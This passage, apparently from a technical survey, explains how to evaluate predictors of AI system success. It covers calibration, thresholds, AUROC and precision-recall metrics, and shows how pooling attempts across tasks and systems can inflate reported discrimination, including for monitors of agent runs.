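Isotonic regression lowers the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.142. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends this reduction, here 0.052, as a measure of miscalibration, because the method sets the bins automatically. On so few items, though, it largely fits noise. It assigns items 1 and 2 a probability of 1 based on two successes, and if a new item given that probability failed, the logarithmic score would be infinite.

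Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the ranking of the predictions. Neither does Platt scaling, as long as its slope is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, but it can make them equal, and then no threshold can separate them.

None of these methods can fix the chemistry and law predictor, because they all give equal predictions the same corrected value. Fitting a separate correction for each subject would work, giving 0.9 for chemistry and 0.5 for law. This would also improve the ranking, but only because the corrected predictions would use information about the subject.

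A correction also depends on new inputs being similar to those used to fit it. Sarfati and colleagues tested a Qwen model on 580 attempts at unfamiliar competition mathematics. Confidence based on the model's word probabilities still had an ECE of 0.270 after isotonic recalibration, while a probe had an ECE of 0.083 without correction.

### Thresholds chosen in advance

Calibration matters most when a user has to choose a threshold before seeing results. A user who can accept errors on 20 per cent of accepted inputs might accept every input with a prediction of 0.8 or more. If the predictor is calibrated on those inputs, their success rate equals their average prediction, which is at least 0.8, so the user needs no graded examples to choose the threshold. If the same threshold were applied to the forecasting model's stated confidence, answers at 0.93 would pass and 30 per cent of them would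 be wrong.

Overall ECE can be low even when a rule that accepts only outputs with predictions above a high threshold is unsafe. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs get a prediction of 0.99 but the system succeeds on only 80 per cent of them, while all other predictions are perfectly calibrated. ECE is less than 0.01, but a user who accepts only outputs with predictions of 0.99 gets twenty times as many errors as expected. Users who set a high threshold need to know the calibration above it, and need enough graded examples there to measure it.

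A threshold carried from one set of tasks to another causes similar trouble. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this on 12 open-weight models that take images and text, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They drew up to 60 items from each of five benchmarks and pooled them. For each model and prediction method, they found the threshold that maximized the total number of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and applied it unchanged to each benchmark.

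The table shows results for two of the methods, averaged over the 12 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the easier ScienceQA and the harder MMMU. P(true) shows the model its own answer and takes the probability it gives to "true". Token entropy generates the answer again with more randomness and measures how uncertain the model is at its least certain word.

| | ScienceQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
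| Answers that were correct | 84.9% | 45.8% |
| P(true), AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| P(true), correct decisions | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Token entropy, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Token entropy, correct decisions | 85.7% | 56.1% |

On ScienceQA, P(true) ranked answers well, but its threshold led to far worse decisions than accepting every answer, which would have been right 84.9 per cent of the time. Only 15.1 per cent of the answers were wrong, so the correct answers that the threshold rejected must have made up at least 20 per cent of the total. On MMMU, token entropy ranked answers better than P(true) did, but its threshold led to worse decisions. They were only slightly better than rejecting every answer, which would have been right 54.2 per cent of the time.

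If a predictor were calibrated on each benchmark separately, a threshold of one half would give the most correct decisions on all of them. The results suggest that the same score corresponded to different success rates on different benchmarks. The test was also fairly lenient, because the items used to choose the thresholds came from the same benchmarks and were part of the final evaluation. The thresholds might do worse on a new benchmark.

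Before recalibration on the pooled items, P(true) had an ECE of 0.25 and stated confidence had one of 0.29. Recalibration brought every method to between 0.11 and 0.13, but this was no better than always predicting the pooled error rate, which had an ECE of 0.110. That constant prediction had an ECE above zero because the error rate varied between benchmarks. The Brier score did separate the methods, and the best scored 0.192 compared with 0.233 for the constant prediction.

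A user with graded examples from the new task can use them to choose a new threshold, and some methods for choosing it give a statistical guarantee on errors among the accepted outputs.

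## Discrimination and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and the area under it (AUROC) measure how well a predictor scores successes higher than failures. A user who can choose a threshold from graded examples needs only this ranking, so the scores don't have to be true probabilities. The name "receiver operating characteristic" comes from the study of signal detection.

### From the curve to the pairs

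At any threshold, the *true-positive rate* is the share of all successes that the user accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of all failures that the user accepts. The *ROC curve* plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. It starts at (0, 0), where the user accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the user accepts everything. These are some of its points for the ten-item example.

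| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each newly accepted success moves the curve up by 1/6, and each newly accepted failure moves it right by 1/4. The area under the curve therefore consists of four strips, one per failure, each 1/4 wide. The height of a strip is the share of successes that score higher than that failure. The failures at 0.85, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 have 2, 5, 5 and 6 successes above them, so

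AUROC = (1/4)(2/6 + 5/6 + 5/6 + 6/6) = 18/24 = 0.75

The same argument works for any number of successes and failures, so the area always equals the share of success-failure pairs in the right order. If a success and a failure have the same score, the threshold admits both at once and the curve moves diagonally, which adds half of that pair's area. For a random success with score S₁ and a random failure with score S₀,

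AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀)

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists using one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The coarse scale created many ties, which slightly lowered the area found by counting pairs. Ties probably also slightly lower the AUROC of language models that state their confidence using only a couple of dozen different numbers.

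### What AUROC ignores

Only the order of the scores affects AUROC, so halving every prediction in the example ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC at 0.75.

A predictor can be perfect at calibration or discrimination and still do badly at the other. One that gives 0.6 to all ten items is perfectly calibrated, but all 24 success-failure pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second predictor might give 0.02 to each of the six successes and 0.01 to each of the four failures. Its AUROC is 1, yet it puts the chance of success at 2 per cent or less for a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.576, compared with 0.24 for the constant predictor.

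A calibrated predictor has an AUROC of 0.5 only if it gives every input the same probability. If its predictions vary, inputs with higher predicted probabilities succeed more often, so it ranks inputs better than chance.

AUROC ignores scale, which helps when comparing signals that aren't probabilities, such as the self-ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected. On their standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8.4 for open-source ones. But ranking metrics don't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of success. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models, and 81 of the 146 that tried to predict correctness reported only ranking metrics.

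### Comparing systems of different accuracy

AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the base rate. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that it can "seamlessly" compare predictors for language models of different accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also uses AUROC, because the outcomes it predicts differ greatly in frequency, with models declining to answer between 6 and 83 per cent of the time.

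AUROC is independent of the base rate only in a narrow sense. The true-positive rate depends only on successes, and the false-positive rate only on failures. If an evaluator discards a random half of the failures, the base rate rises but the expected AUROC doesn't change. However, the inputs a more accurate system fails on are rarely a random sample of those a weaker system fails on.

Suppose half of a benchmark's inputs are easy and half are hard. System A succeeds on 90 per cent of the easy inputs and 10 per cent of the hard ones, while system B succeeds on 90 and 70 per cent. For each system, a predictor assigns every input the system's success rate on that input's group. Its AUROC is 0.90 for A and 0.66 for B. The predictor has the same information and is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but its AUROC is lower for B because B's success rates differ less between the groups.

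Medical researchers call this the effect of case mix. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated applying a prediction model to new patients who were more alike than the original ones. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, even though the relationship between patient characteristics and outcomes was unchanged. AUROC can also stay the same when a predictor gets worse. In another simulation, the new patients were more varied and their characteristics had weaker effects on outcomes. AUROC stayed at 0.92, but it would have been 0.96 if the model's predictions had still been right.

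AUROC also depends on the inputs for language models, and the effect differs between methods. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) tested several methods on answers from GPT-4.1. P(true) had an AUROC of 0.895 on the science questions in SciQ and 0.632 on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.625 on SciQ and 0.754 on SimpleQA. The ranking of these two methods reversed between the datasets, so testing on only one would give the wrong impression of how they compare on the other.

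Nieboer and colleagues check a predictor that gives probabilities by simulating outcomes from those probabilities and calculating AUROC on the simulated outcomes. The result is the AUROC to expect if every predicted probability is right. They tried this with a model of deaths after brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 on its original data. In a second study, the model's AUROC was 0.68 and the expected value was 0.69, because the patients were harder to tell apart. In a third, its AUROC was 0.69 but the expected value was 0.77, so the shortfall came from the model's predictions. The same check would help explain a difference in AUROC between two AI systems or two benchmarks. Pooling several tasks complicates AUROC further, because many pairs then compare inputs from different tasks.

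### When failures are rare

A user who wants to know what share of the rejected inputs would have failed can use a *precision-recall curve* with failure as the positive class. This share is the *precision*, and the curve plots it against *recall*, the share of all failures that the user rejects, as the threshold changes. The ROC curve doesn't show precision directly.

Suppose a system fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, or 1 per cent, and the scores of successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.965. The table shows three possible thresholds.

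| Failures rejected, of 100 | Successes rejected, of 9,900 | Precision | Failure rate among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 50% | 0.51% |
| 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 99 | 4,024 | 2.4% | 0.02% |

At the middle threshold, the predictor rejects 90 per cent of failures and only 10 per cent of successes. These rates look excellent on a ROC curve, but 11 of every 12 rejected inputs would have succeeded. If half of the inputs were failures, the same rates would give a precision of 90 per cent.

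Precision was similarly low in a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on rheumatology exam questions. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that rejecting answers with a probability below 0.90 would have sent 37 Spanish answers and 45 English ones for review, but only three of the Spanish answers and four of the English ones were wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a review costs. In the invented example, rejecting 1,080 inputs cuts the failure rate among the rest by almost nine-tenths, which may be well worth 990 unnecessary reviews.

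*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision-recall curves for unbalanced data because precision changes with the mix of classes. Random scores give a precision equal to the failure rate, so the baseline for the area under the curve is 0.01 in the example, compared with 0.5 for AUROC. An area of 0.3 would be much better than chance in the example but worse than chance if half of the inputs were failures.

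But rarity alone doesn't make this area the better score, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved. For each failure, let t be its score, F(t) the share of successes that score no higher than t, and R(t) the share of all inputs that do. If there are no ties between successes and failures, then, averaging over failures,

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

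AUPRC = 1 − (base rate) × E[F(t)/R(t)]

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Dividing by R(t) gives extra weight to mistakes among the lowest-scoring inputs, where R(t) is small.

The ten-item example shows the effect. Items 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, as are items 8 and 9. Swapping the scores of either pair raises AUROC by 1/24, to 0.79. AUPRC, calculated as the mean of the precision at each failure, rises from 0.73 to 0.81 if items 8 and 9 swap scores, but only to 0.75 if items 3 and 4 do. Yet item 3, with a prediction of 0.85, is the failure a cautious user is most likely to accept.

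AUPRC with failure as the positive class therefore suits someone who can check only a limited number of inputs and wants to find as many failures as possible among them. It is a poor choice for someone who worries most about failures with high scores. Making success the positive class puts more weight on those failures, but in the example with 1 per cent failures it also raises the baseline to 0.99, so all useful predictors have an AUPRC between 0.99 and 1.

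McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with more positive cases. In one simulation of two groups with positive rates of 5 and 1 per cent, choosing by AUPRC made the ranking worse for the 1 per cent group. A developer who chose a success predictor this way might improve predictions for tasks that the system often fails and neglect tasks that it rarely fails.

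### The strict end of the ROC curve

Success is again the positive class, so a false positive is an accepted failure. A user who can tolerate few of these will use only the left end of the ROC curve. *Partial AUROC* is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, often divided by that rate so that a perfect predictor scores 1.

Up to a false-positive rate of 0.25, the ten-item predictor has an area of 0.25 × 2/6, or 0.083, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.33. The alternative ranking from the first section, which also has an AUROC of 0.75, scores 0.67 because it places four of the six successes above its first failure. On this scale, random scores would average half the false-positive limit, which is 0.125 here. Some software rescales the result so that chance is 0.5, so anyone publishing a figure needs to state which version it is.

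A simpler measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If no failures are accepted, it is 2/6 for the first ranking and 4/6 for the second. However, it uses only one point on the curve. With 100 failures in the test set and a false-positive limit of 1 per cent, the second-highest score among the failures sets the acceptance threshold.

Neither measure limits the error rate among accepted inputs. Accepting 10 per cent of failures and 90 per cent of successes gives a selective risk of 0.11 per cent if failures make up 1 per cent of inputs, and 10 per cent if they make up half. A user with a fixed error tolerance also has to consider the base rate.

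### How precise is an AUROC?

Ten items make 24 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each item appears in several of them. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this. With n₁ successes, n₀ failures and a true area θ,

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random successes both outscore a random failure, and Q₂ is the probability that a random success outscores two random failures. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). In the ten-item example, these give a standard error of 0.16. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.44 to 1.06, so the predictor may be no better than chance. The impossible upper limit is a sign that the symmetric interval doesn't work here. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when the area is close to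 1 or the sample is small.

The smaller class limits the precision of the AUROC estimate. As the number of successes grows, the variance falls towards (Q₁ − θ²)/n₀, where n₀ is the number of failures. It can't fall further without more failures because AUROC is an average over failures, each of which contributes one strip under the ROC curve. Extra successes make the estimate of each strip's height more precise but don't add strips.

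For normally distributed scores and a true AUROC of 0.85, 40 successes and 40 failures give a standard error of 0.042. Adding 3,960 successes lowers it only to 0.030, while a much smaller test set with 400 of each gives 0.013. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ are unreliable when the classes are as unequal as 4,000 successes and 40 failures. They give a standard error of 0.021 if success is the positive class and 0.038 if failure is, although AUROC is the same either way. Estimating Q₁ and Q₂ from the data is safer, as is using a bootstrap, which recalculates AUROC on many random resamples.

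Comparing two predictors takes more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 cases of each class for each predictor. If the system fails 1 per cent of the time, it takes about 17,600 attempts per predictor to collect 176 failures. Testing both predictors on the same attempts usually reduces the number needed, because the errors in their estimated areas tend to be positively correlated. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows how to allow for that correlation.

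Repeated attempts at the same question also carry less information than the same number of attempts at different questions. Sarfati and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions, keeping all attempts at each one together. The choice of unit can greatly affect the width of the intervals. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), which tested whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from particular books, found very wide intervals when it calculated AUROC by book and much narrower ones when it pooled the paragraphs. The narrower intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because paragraphs from the same book are not independent.

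As systems improve, failures become scarcer and AUROC gets harder to estimate. The rheumatology study gives no AUROC for a model with fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones, and reports that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol made too few errors on the exam to assess their discrimination. Even with five failures, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.2, and a single correct answer wrongly graded as a failure could lower it as much.

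## Base rates and pooling across tasks

Researchers usually calculate a success predictor's AUROC by pooling attempts at many tasks. Most success-failure pairs then consist of a success at one task and a failure at another, and a predictor can rank these pairs correctly just by telling easy tasks from hard ones.

In the first section's example, an agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easier task and 0.1 to every attempt at the harder one. Across both tasks, ten attempts succeeded and ten failed, which makes 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

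| Success at | Failure at | Pairs | Pairs in the right order (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | Harder task | 81 | 81 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Easier task | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. The Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always predicting the overall base rate of 0.5, so the Brier skill score is 0.64. The predictor is also perfectly calibrated. But it has no information about any single run, so it can't help a user find the one failed attempt at the easier task.

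The skill score depends on which base rate is the baseline. If the baseline is each task's own success rate, the predictor does no better than the baseline and has a skill of zero. All of the 0.64 comes from the difference between the two tasks' success rates.

### Same-task and cross-task pairs

AUROC is an average over success-failure pairs, with ties counted as half. Suppose task u has Sᵤ successes and Fᵤ failures. It has SᵤFᵤ pairs of its own, and there are (Σ Sᵤ)(Σ Fᵤ) pairs altogether, so the share of pairs that come from the same task is

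w = Σ SᵤFᵤ / [(Σ Sᵤ)(Σ Fᵤ)]

Taking the average over same-task pairs and cross-task pairs separately, and then combining the two, gives

pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (between-task AUROC)

In the Django example, w is 18/100, the within-task AUROC is 0.5, and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. Weighted by w, these again give 0.90. Any predictor whose only input is the task gives all attempts at a task the same score, so every same-task pair is a tie and its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

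If every task has the same number of attempts, w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks, however many attempts there are. With 500 tasks, at least 99.8 per cent of pairs are therefore cross-task. With one attempt per task, w is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a pooled AUROC from such data can't show that a predictor has any information about the attempt itself, because differences in task difficulty alone could produce it.

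Pooling can also hide skill. Suppose a monitor covers two tasks, each with five successes and five failures. It scores successes 0.9 and failures 0.8 on the first task, and successes 0.2 and failures 0.1 on the second. Its within-task AUROC is 1. But its between-task AUROC is 0.5, because every success at the first task scores above every failure at the second, while every success at the second scores below every failure at the first. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75. The same problem arises when a medical test's results vary with some characteristic of the patient. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that the pooled curve can then lie above or below the curve that adjusts for the characteristic.

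### Monitors that watch an agent work

Several research groups have built monitors that follow an agent's run and predict whether it will fail, often with reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tests how much of this performance comes from task difficulty, using public collections of runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times.

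| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Model-task combinations with both outcomes | Success-failure pairs from the same model and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama 3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 40.6% | 0.068% |

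The last collection also has 5,000 runs by a second model, Qwen3.6-35B, on the same 500 tasks. All the collections except LiveClawBench consist of coding tasks. In every row, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs are between different model-task combinations.

The researchers built a "difficulty oracle" that scores each run by the failure rate of the same model's other runs on the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on the SWE-rebench runs. These scores are as good as those of the best published monitors, although the oracle uses no information from the run it is scoring and does no better than chance at ranking runs within a task.

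The oracle requires earlier attempts at the task, but cruder information about difficulty can also beat a monitor. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's difficulty labels and subject areas gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that monitored the run had a pooled AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54. Task difficulty was also predictive on four non-coding sets of tasks from another benchmark, tau2-bench, where each task's failure rate alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98.

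Existing monitors did little better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt one called Automata and came close to its published AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799), but after one turn it scored only 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within task. Another monitor, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, which can only reflect the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes on the internal activations of the two Latent Programming Horizons models averaged 0.51. For Laguna-XS.2, the data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

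The signal grows as a run goes on. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. The signal was also stronger for weaker models. On LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest of the 17 models and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so results from a weak agent may not apply to a stronger one.

Choosing checkpoints by the fraction of a run completed can make early prediction look more accurate than it is. Automata scored 0.630 a quarter of the way through a run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn where about the same amount of the run was visible. The quarter point depends on the run's final length, which is unknown during a live run and which alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614.

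### Stopping a run or choosing another task

The same study replayed recorded runs to find out which kind of information helps solve more tasks within a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picked an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and deducted the tokens that run had used from the budget. For Qwen3.6-35B with 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in rotation solved 53 of the 500. An adaptive policy that started from another model's success rates and favoured tasks likely to be solved with few tokens solved 162. A policy given the exact success rates solved 173.

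The researchers then let policies abort a run after five turns if Automata predicted failure. On 250 held-out tasks with Laguna-XS.2, policies that only aborted runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than policies that only chose between tasks, and did no better than plain rotation. When the policy that chose between tasks could also abort runs, it solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than before, differences that chance could explain.

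In simulations of monitors with different within-task AUROCs, aborting began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's mistakes fell mostly on harder tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 or more. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. Early monitors reach within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55.

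These thresholds apply to saving tokens. A user who wants to stop a run before it deletes a database would accept many more false alarms, and could find a weaker monitor worthwhile. The replay also gave the choosing policies each task's average cost, calculated from the full record, and a user facing new tasks wouldn't have that average. It tested aborting at only one point, after five turns, when the signal is weak. The study cites FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and reportedly cuts token use by 15 to 20 per cent.

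### Reasoning traces and token certainty

An earlier study reported that a probe on a reasoning model's activations could predict a correct answer after only four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut reconstructed the study on public data, using 256 answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 maths problems, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Among answers to the same problem, the probe's AUROC was 0.496 (95 per cent interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning.

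Task difficulty alone can explain pooled results of this size. Bulut took 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems and predicted whether each answer was correct from the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.873, even though for 92 per cent of problems there was only one other answer. The same method reached 0.917 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, with 256 answers per question from another model.

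A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average activations detected some within-problem signal, scoring 0.556 after 32 tokens. The signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems with enough failures to analyse. Separate probes for those three problems scored between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of the three, the failed answers were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

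Other work finds more signal within questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and reports an AUROC of 0.740 for a probe that reads the model's activations before the model states an answer. The test used only 73 held-out pairs, so the interval is wide, from 0.636 to 0.831. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a probe on sampled answers. Its within-question AUROC was well above chance on every dataset, but always below its overall AUROC. Counting how often each answer appeared among the samples worked about as well as the probe.

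*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated five reasoning models' probabilities were on their most likely next tokens, using competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The best measure, averaged over a whole answer, had an AUROC of 0.583 when a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question were compared, and 0.801 when the two answers were to different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure because 99.05 per cent of pairs were of that kind. AUROC was higher for different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

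Part of that gap comes from which questions each comparison includes. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing to the within-question score, but they are often the easiest to tell apart from the others. When Zhou and colleagues ranked only the questions with both outcomes by success rate, the chance of ordering two questions correctly fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

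### Mixed benchmarks and many-step runs

The identity applies to any grouping, including the sections of a benchmark. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested confidence measures on a benchmark of questions involving sound and images. Accuracy on its four sections ranged from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent. The table compares two measures for answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Semantic volume measures how much repeated answers vary, and average grounding measures how closely the steps of the model's reasoning match the sound and images.

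| | AUROC, sections pooled | AUROC, average of four sections |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Average grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 |

Semantic volume does better on the pooled data but slightly worse on average within sections, because its scores happen to be higher on the easier sections. Ghinassi and colleagues use the section average as their main result, but they still use pooled data for some direct comparisons between methods because they argue that the effect of section difficulty largely cancels. It cancels only if both methods track section difficulty equally well, and these two evidently don't.

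When an agent states its confidence at every step, pooling the steps gives long runs more weight. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the outcome of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Before training, the agent completed 20 per cent of its episodes, but only about 6 per cent of steps came from successful episodes, because failures lasted longer. As a result, when all steps were pooled, giving earlier steps higher scores did at least as well as using the trained agent's confidence.

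Restricting the comparison to the first three steps removes that advantage. On those steps, four versions of the training raised pooled AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, so the agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Within-task AUROC showed no clear change, but those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate improvement. In a second environment, TextWorld, training raised within-task AUROC over the first three steps by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130).

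### Pooling across systems

If the data include several systems, a predictor can also score well by recognising which systems are strong. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets

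P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

They then replaced the difficulties with cruder values while keeping the abilities.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the results | 0.937 |
| Average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| Same for every task | 0.715 |

When every task has the same difficulty, AUROC is the probability that the agent behind a random success has a higher ability than the agent behind a random failure. The 0.715 therefore contains no information about tasks. Using benchmark averages raises it to 0.806 but still doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer instead judge difficulty predictors by how well they rank tasks within a benchmark. Their best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted difficulties, and 0.23 on benchmarks it hadn't seen (1 would be a perfect ranking).

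The size of the effect depends on the mix of systems. On LiveClawBench, predicting success only from which of the 17 models made the run gave an AUROC of 0.568, and most of the cross-unit discrimination came from differences between tasks.

Someone routing inputs between systems needs to compare the systems on the same input. A predictor that has learned only which system is best overall doesn't help, because the user could send every input to that system without it. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) reports a similar problem with two groups of open models. Classifiers estimated whether each model's answer was correct, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest estimate. On questions where the models disagreed, the chosen answer was right 54.7 per cent of the time for one group and 52.6 per cent for the other. This was no better than combining the models' probabilities directly, and a perfect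 choice would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The classifiers tended to favour the models that were strongest overall, and their AUROCs for answers to the same question were only 0.67 and 0.63.

### When pooling is appropriate

Knowing how difficult a task is helps people decide what to attempt. A predictor that runs before the system starts can't score above 0.5 within a task, but this isn't a flaw in the predictor. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two Django tasks, a user can decide which bug to give to the agent and which to fix by hand.

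The budget replay supports this, and so does an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens, the stronger, question-level signal, to decide how many answers to sample for each question, instead of always sampling 256. With majority voting in both cases, this cut generated tokens by 82 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 78.7 to 78.4 per cent. Giving more weight to answers with high certainty in their last 500 tokens, a weaker signal about individual answers, then raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent.

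Pooling across tasks is misleading when it adds comparisons that the user will never make. A company that uses an agent only to fix Django bugs gains nothing from a predictor's ability to tell Django bugs from olympiad problems. The scored attempts should differ from each other in the same ways as the options the user chooses between.

| Decision | Attempts to compare | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
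| Which tasks to give to a system | Same system, different tasks of the kind the user has | Average success rate for each type of task |
| Which system to give a task to | Same task, different systems | Each system's average success rate |
| Which run to stop, or which answer to keep | Same system, same task | 0.5, and a score based on the length of the run so far |

### Problems with within-task scores

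Within-task scoring needs repeated attempts, which are expensive for agents and which many benchmarks don't record. It also needs tasks with both outcomes, because the AUROC is undefined if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If a task's success rate is q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

A task counts towards a within-task score only if the system's attempts at it include both a success and a failure. With ten attempts, the chance of this is 65 per cent for a task that the system solves nine times in ten and under 10 per cent for one that it solves 99 times in 100. As a system gets more reliable, fewer tasks count, and those that do may not be typical. The score also leaves out tasks that the system always fails, which may be the most important ones for a user to avoid.

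Tasks can also be weighted in different ways. The identity weights each task by its number of success-failure pairs, so a task with five successes in ten attempts has 25 pairs and counts almost three times as much as one with nine successes, which has 9. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives equal weight to every problem that has both successes and failures. For Zhou and colleagues' best certainty measure, the within-question AUROC was 0.583 with pair weighting and 0.615 with equal weighting.

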